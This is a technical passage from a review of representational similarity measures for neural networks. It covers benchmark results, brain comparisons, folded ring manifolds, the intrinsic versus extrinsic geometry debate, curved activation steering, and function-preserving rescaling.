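| Topology divergence | 0.09 | −0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
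| Weighted CCA | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The neighbour measure here is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one. Topology divergence compares how points join into connected groups as a distance threshold rises.

No measure scored highest on every test, even for this one network. The results also changed with the type of data. Neighbour overlap separated the random-label groups perfectly in ResNet18 but scored only 0.35 on the same test with BERT, where CKA scored 0.59. On the shortcut test with BERT, neighbour overlap scored highest at 0.64, and CKA scored 0.38.

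Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour measures did best on graphs, and Jaccard similarity did best on vision. Procrustes was always in the top half, while RSA did not stand out. CCA, topological measures and simple summary statistics generally did worse than the other families.

Small choices in preparing the data also affected the scores. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same overall size. The unscaled version scored higher in the random-label test with BERT (0.86 versus 0.49), but the scaled version scored higher in the noise test with ResNet18 (0.71 versus 0.58).

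A measure can score well without detecting matching structure. In the random-label test on one graph network, RSA, Procrustes and neighbour overlap scored between 0.42 and 0.43. Uniformity difference scored 0.90, although it reduces each representation to a single number for how evenly its points cover a sphere. Shuffling which inputs correspond would not change its value. The higher score may be partly because every network in the fully random group memorised a different set of random labels, so there was little reason to expect their representations to match point by point.

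The tests also favour large differences. Klabunde and colleagues checked the networks' accuracy after training and dropped groups that were not clearly separated. This makes the right answer more certain, but a measure could pass and still miss subtler changes.

### Behaviour and model families give different rankings

Two studies of vision models show how much the results depend on what counts as the right answer. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models on 20 sets of images to test whether models with similar representations also made similar classifications and mistakes.

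In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether a measure could group 35 models into families by architecture and training method. They scored this with d′, the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Measure | Correlation with behaviour (Bo and colleagues) | Separation of families, d′ (Wu and colleagues) |
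|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 | 2.96 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | 3.91 |
| RSA | 0.53 | 3.95 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 | 2.09 |
| CCA | 0.22 | 1.02 to 1.55 |

Linear predictivity (a regression that predicts one network's activations from the other's) and CCA came last on both criteria, but the order of the top three measures on one criterion was almost reversed on the other. One reason may be that architecture had little effect on behaviour. The best behavioural measure in Bo and colleagues' study separated architectures with a d′ of only 0.61, while even the weakest separated trained from untrained networks with a d′ of 1.68. A measure that separates architectures well may therefore be detecting differences that hardly affect what the models do.

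Wu and colleagues also combined the measures. They linked each model to those it most resembles under each measure, then repeatedly strengthened the links that the measures share. This raised d′ to 12.42. Some of the gain could come from the strengthening itself, because it tightens any cluster. Applying the same procedure to one measure alone would show how much the combination adds.

### Comparisons with the brain

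Brain recordings have a known right answer when the same region is recorded in several people. Wu and colleagues used functional MRI recordings of ten visual regions in four people, and expected the same region in two people to be more alike than different regions. RSA, CKA and other measures that preserve geometry again did better than linear predictivity. Lin and Kriegeskorte used the same kind of test for their topological version of RSA.

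It is not known which artificial network is most like the brain, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Ansh Soni and colleagues reported in 2024 that different measures rank models inconsistently. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* describes a similar conflict. On Brain-Score, a benchmark of similarity to the brain, models that classified images more accurately scored higher, up to a plateau. But a study using RSA found that more complex models matched neural activity less well. These are separate studies, so they may have differed in more than the measure.

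A high score alone can also be misleading. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusts artificial data until they score highly against brain recordings. Bo and colleagues summarise the results as showing that linear predictivity and CKA can be high even when the data do not encode the variables the task requires. They also found that trained networks could predict the activations of untrained ones well, which shows how little a good regression fit may require.

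Other conclusions about the brain are more stable. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2026) used RSA to compare 31 vision and language models with functional MRI from eight people who had viewed natural scenes. They divided the cortex into 360 regions, and those whose dissimilarity matrices matched best across people also matched the vision models best. A power law fitted this relationship closely (R² = 0.94). Several variants of RSA produced a similar map.

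This is consistent with the unstable rankings. A map compares regions, which differ greatly in how reliably they respond to images, and a region with unreliable responses will score low under almost any measure. A ranking compares models, which can have nearly equal scores, so a small change in the measure can reorder them.

Repeating the map with CKA would be a weak check because CKA and RSA are closely related. With straight-line distances, both match the folded ring to the merged ring, so they could give the same results everywhere and still be wrong about a fold. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla themselves caution that global similarity can miss subtle dimensions that matter for behaviour.

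### Why a high rank says little about folds

None of these benchmarks deliberately varies folding or curvature. A measure that handles folds badly could still rank first if the networks have no folds, or if networks in the same group fold in the same way. Its error could even improve its score. If training on correct labels folded a representation and training on random labels did not, a measure that is too sensitive to folds would easily separate the two groups.

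The choice of measures also limits the evidence from ReSi. It uses a linear kernel for CKA, correlation distance for RSA and cosine similarity for finding neighbours. It does not test narrow Gaussian kernels or RSA with geodesic distances, which the results on the rings suggest would handle folds better. Five of its six tests also use only the last hidden layer of a classifier, on inputs that do not trace a known curve or surface.

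Ding and colleagues test similarity measures by deleting principal components, which can turn a fold into a merger. This is the closest existing test, but it doesn't show whether a measure can detect that two representations differ only by bending.

Straight-line (Euclidean) distance may also be the right choice for predicting behaviour. *Measures of Neural Similarity* judges distances within a brain region by whether they predict which items a classifier confuses. On a noisy folded ring, a classifier would often confuse January with July, so Euclidean distance would do better than geodesic distance on this test. A benchmark for folded data therefore needs two sets of right answers, one for distance along the manifold and one for confusion under noise.

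### A test that varies the fold

One could build such a benchmark from the rings by giving the folded ring's second pair of coordinates an amplitude a and increasing a from zero in small steps, while rescaling the ring to keep its length fixed. The intrinsic geometry then stays the same. Above a = 0.5, opposite months are no longer the furthest apart. The distance between opposite months shrinks from 2 at a = 0 to 0.49 at a = 2 and 0.10 at a = 10.

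At each step, the measure has to decide whether the ring is more like the plain ring or the merged ring. By the intrinsic standard, the answer is always the plain ring. Without noise, the measures begin to make errors at very different amplitudes:

| Measure | Inputs | Errors begin above |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with squared distances, linear CKA, Procrustes | 12 months or 360 dates | a = 1 |
| Single nearest neighbour | 12 months | a = 1.93 |
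| Ten nearest neighbours, or path lengths through them | 360 dates | a = 11.5 |

In the first row, the error is favouring the merged ring. In the other two rows, it is the first false neighbour across the fold. CCA can't distinguish the two rings at any amplitude above zero, because it gives both a score of 1.

Adding noise provides the second set of answers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each unit, an observer choosing between January and July would be right 69% of the time at a = 10, and almost always at a = 2. The benchmark should embed the rings in layers of different widths. It should also vary the noise and the number of dates separately, since either can make a neighbour graph fail. Shuffling the dates would give the chance level, as in null calibration.

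The test should also include rings that differ intrinsically but have no fold, such as one that passes through half the year twice as fast as the other half. Otherwise, a measure that rated all rings as identical would get a perfect intrinsic score.

Drawn rings may be easier to compare than the representations a network learns, so the last step is to train networks that take an angle t as input. One group outputs only cos 2t and sin 2t, so it can merge opposite angles. Another also outputs cos t and sin t, so it must keep them apart. Researchers would need to check the hidden layers with cross-validated distances, because networks in the first group could still keep opposite angles apart. They could then measure how sharply the representation folds in each network of the second group, and test whether a measure makes more mistakes as the folds tighten.

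## Whether intrinsic or extrinsic geometry shows what a model encodes

A benchmark for folded representations needs two sets of right answers because there are two defensible views of which geometry matters. The argument for intrinsic geometry has three steps:

1. Bending a manifold without stretching it changes no distance along it.
2. Bending also leaves the manifold's content alone, as long as every input keeps its own position.
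3. A measure of content should ignore changes that leave content alone.

If all three are true, then straight-line distance, RSA, CKA and Procrustes are too sensitive to bending. Linear CKA between the plain and folded rings is only 0.24, although both rings distinguish all twelve months and keep them in the same order.

### What counts as content

If content means whatever some procedure could recover from the activations, then every invertible transformation preserves it, including uneven stretching. Even a ring with the months in random order would carry the full 3.58 bits about the month. Geodesic distances would change in both cases, so they would also fail the standard in step 3.

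Mutual information would pass, but it is a poor tool for comparing layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), the paper that brought CKA to neural networks, points out that in a fully invertible network the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so every pair of layers would get the same score.

A defender of intrinsic geometry therefore has to define content more narrowly, so that it includes the order and spacing of the months but not the bend. Modell and colleagues gave some reason to care about order and spacing when they found that path lengths matched the calendar but cosines between distant dates did not. Their result shows how a model arranges dates, but later layers might not be able to use that arrangement.

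### What the next layer can use

The opposing argument is that the next layer receives only the activation vector, not a map of the manifold. Apart from a normalisation step in many models, that layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations. Position in activation space therefore determines what the layer can easily compute.

A weighted sum of the coordinates can give cos 2t on the folded ring but not on the plain ring. On the plain ring, two ReLUs can separate January and July from April and October by computing the absolute value of the first coordinate, but only the next layer can use the result. The fold removes the need for that extra layer. Geodesic distance does not reflect this difference because it does not distinguish the two rings' shapes.

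This argument doesn't make straight-line distance the only correct measure, though. A weighted sum can amplify a small coordinate or ignore a large one, and some attention heads in Claude align count vectors whose raw cosine similarities are low. Distance affects a linear readout only if large weights are penalized.

### CKA as agreement between readouts

Harvey and colleagues make this cost explicit and show that linear CKA follows from it. Let X be a layer's centred activations, with one row for each of M inputs, and let z be a list of target values, one per input. The readout's weights w maximise

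(1/M) zᵀXw − (b/2)‖w‖²,

which rewards agreement with the target and penalises large weights. The best weights are Xᵀz/(bM), so the readout's output is proportional to XXᵀz, the linear kernel matrix times the target. If a second network has activations Y, the inner product of the two outputs is proportional to

zᵀ(XXᵀ)(YYᵀ)z.

The average over random targets whose values are equally variable and uncorrelated between inputs is proportional to tr(XXᵀYYᵀ). Dividing this average by the typical size of each network's output gives linear CKA.

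On the rings, this explains both scores that seemed wrong. For the target cos t, the readouts from the plain and folded rings both produce a multiple of cos t. For the target cos 2t, the folded ring's readout works, but the plain ring's readout outputs zero for every date. The penalty on weights also makes the folded ring's response to cos 2t four times as strong as its response to cos t. The average agreement over all targets is 0.24, which correctly measures how similar the readouts are. It is misleading only when used to judge which months each ring distinguishes or how it orders them.

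The score of 0.97 between the folded and merged rings is also correct in this sense. But because it averages over targets, it doesn't show that the merged ring's readout outputs zero for cos t, the target that distinguishes January from July.

The assumption that target values are uncorrelated also matters. It means that knowing the target for 1 January doesn't help predict the target for 2 January, but most real quantities that depend on the date, such as temperature, change gradually. Harvey and colleagues give a more general formula that allows for correlated targets. The table applies it to targets that vary more in their once-a-year part (cos t and sin t) than in their twice-a-year part (cos 2t and sin 2t).

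| Once-a-year variance relative to twice-a-year | Folded and plain | Folded and merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary CKA) | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.37 |

The ranking reverses even though every distance is still measured along a straight line. A researcher who knows which quantities matter can therefore avoid the misleading average without measuring along the manifold. Harvey and colleagues also suggest comparing readouts for one chosen target, or finding the targets on which two networks agree most and least.

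The same framework covers other measures. Penalising the size of the readout's output instead of its weights gives a form of CCA, in which low-variance directions count as much as high-variance ones. For suitably normalised activations, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the two networks' readouts are similar on average. Readouts that are similar on average guarantee a small Procrustes distance only if the difference between the networks' kernel matrices is concentrated in a few dimensions.

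*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes that RSA, CKA and Procrustes were not meant to establish that two systems share a mechanism. In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) caution against treating CKA as a direct measure of whether two models can do the same tasks.

In their own experiments, they compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training rearranged the inputs' nearest neighbours but largely preserved the global geometry, and a linear readout trained on one model still worked on the other. They then trained both versions in the same way to produce text embeddings. Across four pairs of models and three benchmarks, the average scores differed by less than 0.7 points, a less consequential change than neighbour overlap alone would have suggested.

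### Steering along curves

Changing a model's activations can show whether it uses a curve, which similarity scores cannot. In steering, researchers replace an activation vector during a run and measure the effect on the output. The usual method moves the vector in a straight line from one concept's average activation towards another's.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering activations in a straight line with steering them along a curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages and another through the model's average output distributions. For each pair of answers, they moved the activation from one answer's average to the other's in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line.

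Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's probability passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along straight lines, it often jumped between non-adjacent concepts, and unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single day or month.

To measure this, the researchers added up the distances from each steered output to the curve of natural outputs. The distance between distributions p and q was −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero if they are identical. They also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would make the output follow its natural curve. The last two columns give the R² between the activation curve and the resulting paths, and between the activation curve and straight lines.

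| Task | Output deviation, curved steering | Output deviation, straight steering | Match, path found from outputs | Match, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, straight steering deviated about 2.8 times as much as steering along the curve. The reverse search is stronger evidence that the curve matters, because it started from outputs and still found paths that bent in a similar way, although the match was only moderate for ages.

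Agreement between activations and outputs was more likely because the activations came from layer 28, close to the end of a 32-layer model, and the answer to each question was the concept itself. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that concepts such as refusal or flattery, which affect outputs less directly, remain untested.

The researchers also studied a case with a real fold. A network learned to predict video frames of a car in a valley, and its image encoder represented the two ends of the track, a wall and a goal, close together. Distances between outputs had a correlation of 0.99 with path lengths along the encoder's curve, but only 0.06 with straight-line distances. However, the researchers calculated these "outputs" as probabilities based on how close each activation was to the average for each position, so the 0.99 is partly a result of the method. The decoded images are more independent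 evidence. The car moved smoothly up the hill when the researchers steered activations along the curve, and became blurred when they steered in a straight line.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steered a whole probability distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve. When they steered the activations in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the predictions with a mean of 500 were spread too widely. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100.

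The task does not require this curvature. For exact normal distributions with a fixed standard deviation, the log-probabilities change linearly with the mean, apart from a term that is the same for every number. A straight line between the two sets of log-probabilities would therefore give the right distribution at every point along it. The curve may come from the model's final normalisation or from its imperfect fit to unlikely numbers.

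Sarfati and colleagues also found that linear readouts distinguished the nine means with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. A readout trained to separate two neighbouring means worked on nearby pairs but failed on distant ones. So the mean was linearly readable everywhere on the curve, but the direction that encoded it changed along the curve. Intrinsic geometry describes how the means are arranged, while the readouts identify which directions carry the information at each point.

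### What steering reveals about geometry

These experiments show that straight paths can move activations into regions where the model's outputs become unnatural, but not that later layers measure distance along the curve. At each step on a path, later layers receive one vector and respond to its position. The curve matters because ordinary inputs produce activations that lie along it.

Curved steering may have a simpler explanation, at least for the weekdays: it might work because it passes through each intermediate cluster, whatever path it takes between them. Gupta and colleagues found that the weekday activations form seven clusters with nothing in between. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that moving between cluster averages, such as those for Wednesday and Thursday, changed the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B smoothly, though they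 admit that the word "manifold" is "partly hope". Steering along straight segments between neighbouring averages would show how much the curve itself adds.

The best path also depends on the aim. On the folded ring, a straight line from January to July changes only the first of the four coordinates, from 1 to −1. The path along the ring passes through every month in between and changes all four. The straight line is better for changing one linear readout without changing the others, while the path along the ring is better for producing activations that normally occur in the network.

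Results are more mixed for methods that must learn the geometry without labels. The method in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) reached the intended answer on all four tasks in an arithmetic benchmark. Its paths gave more natural outputs than the alternatives on tasks with fewer possible answers.

### Distance measured by the output

A third option is to define distance by how much the model's output changes. At the final layer, a language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A small step in activation space changes the logit of token t by cₜ. The Fisher information metric then gives the step the squared length

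Σₜ pₜ (cₜ − c̄)²,

where pₜ is the token's probability and c̄ is the average change, weighted by probability. This is the variance of the logit changes. If all logits rise by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and the step has length zero.

Suppose the only possible outputs are "yes" and "no", and a step raises the logit of "yes" by 0.1. If each has a probability of 50%, the step has length 0.05. If "yes" already has a probability of 99%, the same step has length 0.01, because it barely changes the output.

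In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) derives this metric and notes that two activation vectors with nearly identical output distributions are close under it, even if the straight-line distance between them is large. At earlier layers, one has to trace a step's effect through the rest of the network, as Yu and colleagues do in their relative geodesic method.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) derives a geometry from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a closely related measure of how much two output distributions differ. Steering with this geometry was more controllable and stable than straight-line steering.

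Output-based distance avoids the argument about bending because it counts only differences that affect the output, but it also ignores any content the output does not use. Suppose the network with the folded ring only has to identify which pair of opposite months an input belongs to. January and July then produce the same output, so their output-based distance is zero. This would make it look as if the layer had merged the two months, although it still places them 2 apart. If the task changed to naming the month, the output-based distance would become positive without any change in the activations.

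This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for information that a model encodes but doesn't show in its output. A language model could also encode information that it won't use until several words later, and its next-token distribution need not reflect that information.

### The same function with different representations

Two networks that give the same output for every input can have different internal geometry. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study this in networks with two linear layers, which compute W₂W₁x from an input x. As in the recommendation models that Steck and colleagues studied, the second layer's weights can undo a linear change to the first layer's, so the hidden activations change while the output stays the same.

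For example, we can divide the folded ring's second pair of coordinates by 20 and multiply the next layer's weights on them by 20. The network's outputs stay the same, but linear CKA with the plain ring rises from 0.24 to 1.00, and linear CKA with the merged ring falls from 0.97 to 0.01. Rescaling can also change intrinsic geometry. If we multiply the plain ring's first coordinate by 3 and divide the next layer's weights on it by 3, steps near April become three times as long as steps near January.

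Braun and colleagues chose weights that made a network's hidden activations trace an elephant without changing its outputs. They then trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, and altered its activations for 1,024 training images to form a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every training image.

They also tested how this freedom affects similarity measures. Among linear networks with unconstrained weights, RSA scores fluctuated as the weights changed, even though the function stayed fixed. How well linear regression predicted one network's activations from another's depended mainly on how constrained the two solutions were, not on whether the networks computed the same function.

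Trained networks are unlikely to contain elephants, because some solutions are more robust than others. Braun and colleagues proved that neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs rules out arbitrary hidden geometry. Robustness to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X now holds the inputs as columns. The first term is the size of the hidden activations and the second is the size of the readout weights. Making the sum as small as possible leaves only one table of similarities between inputs, which the training data determine. In the ring example, weights 20 times as large would greatly increase the second term.

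Similarity scores support conclusions about what networks encode only with an extra assumption about how the networks reached their solutions. A score may be low only because of a change of scale that the next layer undoes. Even when the score is high, the later layers may compute different functions from the same hidden activations. Training a readout for the property in question, and then changing that property in the activations, tests the conclusion more directly than another similarity score would.

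Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that hard tasks may supply the missing assumption. They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of nonlinear units a layer needs to solve it. If two networks have no redundant units and their final layers match up to a linear map and a shift, their earlier layers must also match, almost always down to individual units. This is because each ReLU creates a kink where its input crosses zero, and a linear map cannot remove or move that kink.

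RSA and CKA can still miss such a match. Four copies of a unit affect distances exactly as one unit with twice the amplitude does. For example, a ring whose second pair of coordinates has amplitude 1 has a CKA of 0.71 with the plain ring. Replacing each unit in that pair with four copies lowers the score to 0.24, although the copies add no information. Yamins and Nayebi propose removing such redundancy before comparing networks.

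Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of measure matters little when the task is hard enough. Their conclusion assumes that real networks and brains have few redundant units, and that training does not favour the rare exceptions to their theorem. They have not established either assumption. They also predict that linear regression between networks should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA when all the networks perform well. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but Yamins and Nayebi attribute that result to the many untrained and poorly performing networks in the comparison. Repeating the comparison with only accurate networks would test this explanation.
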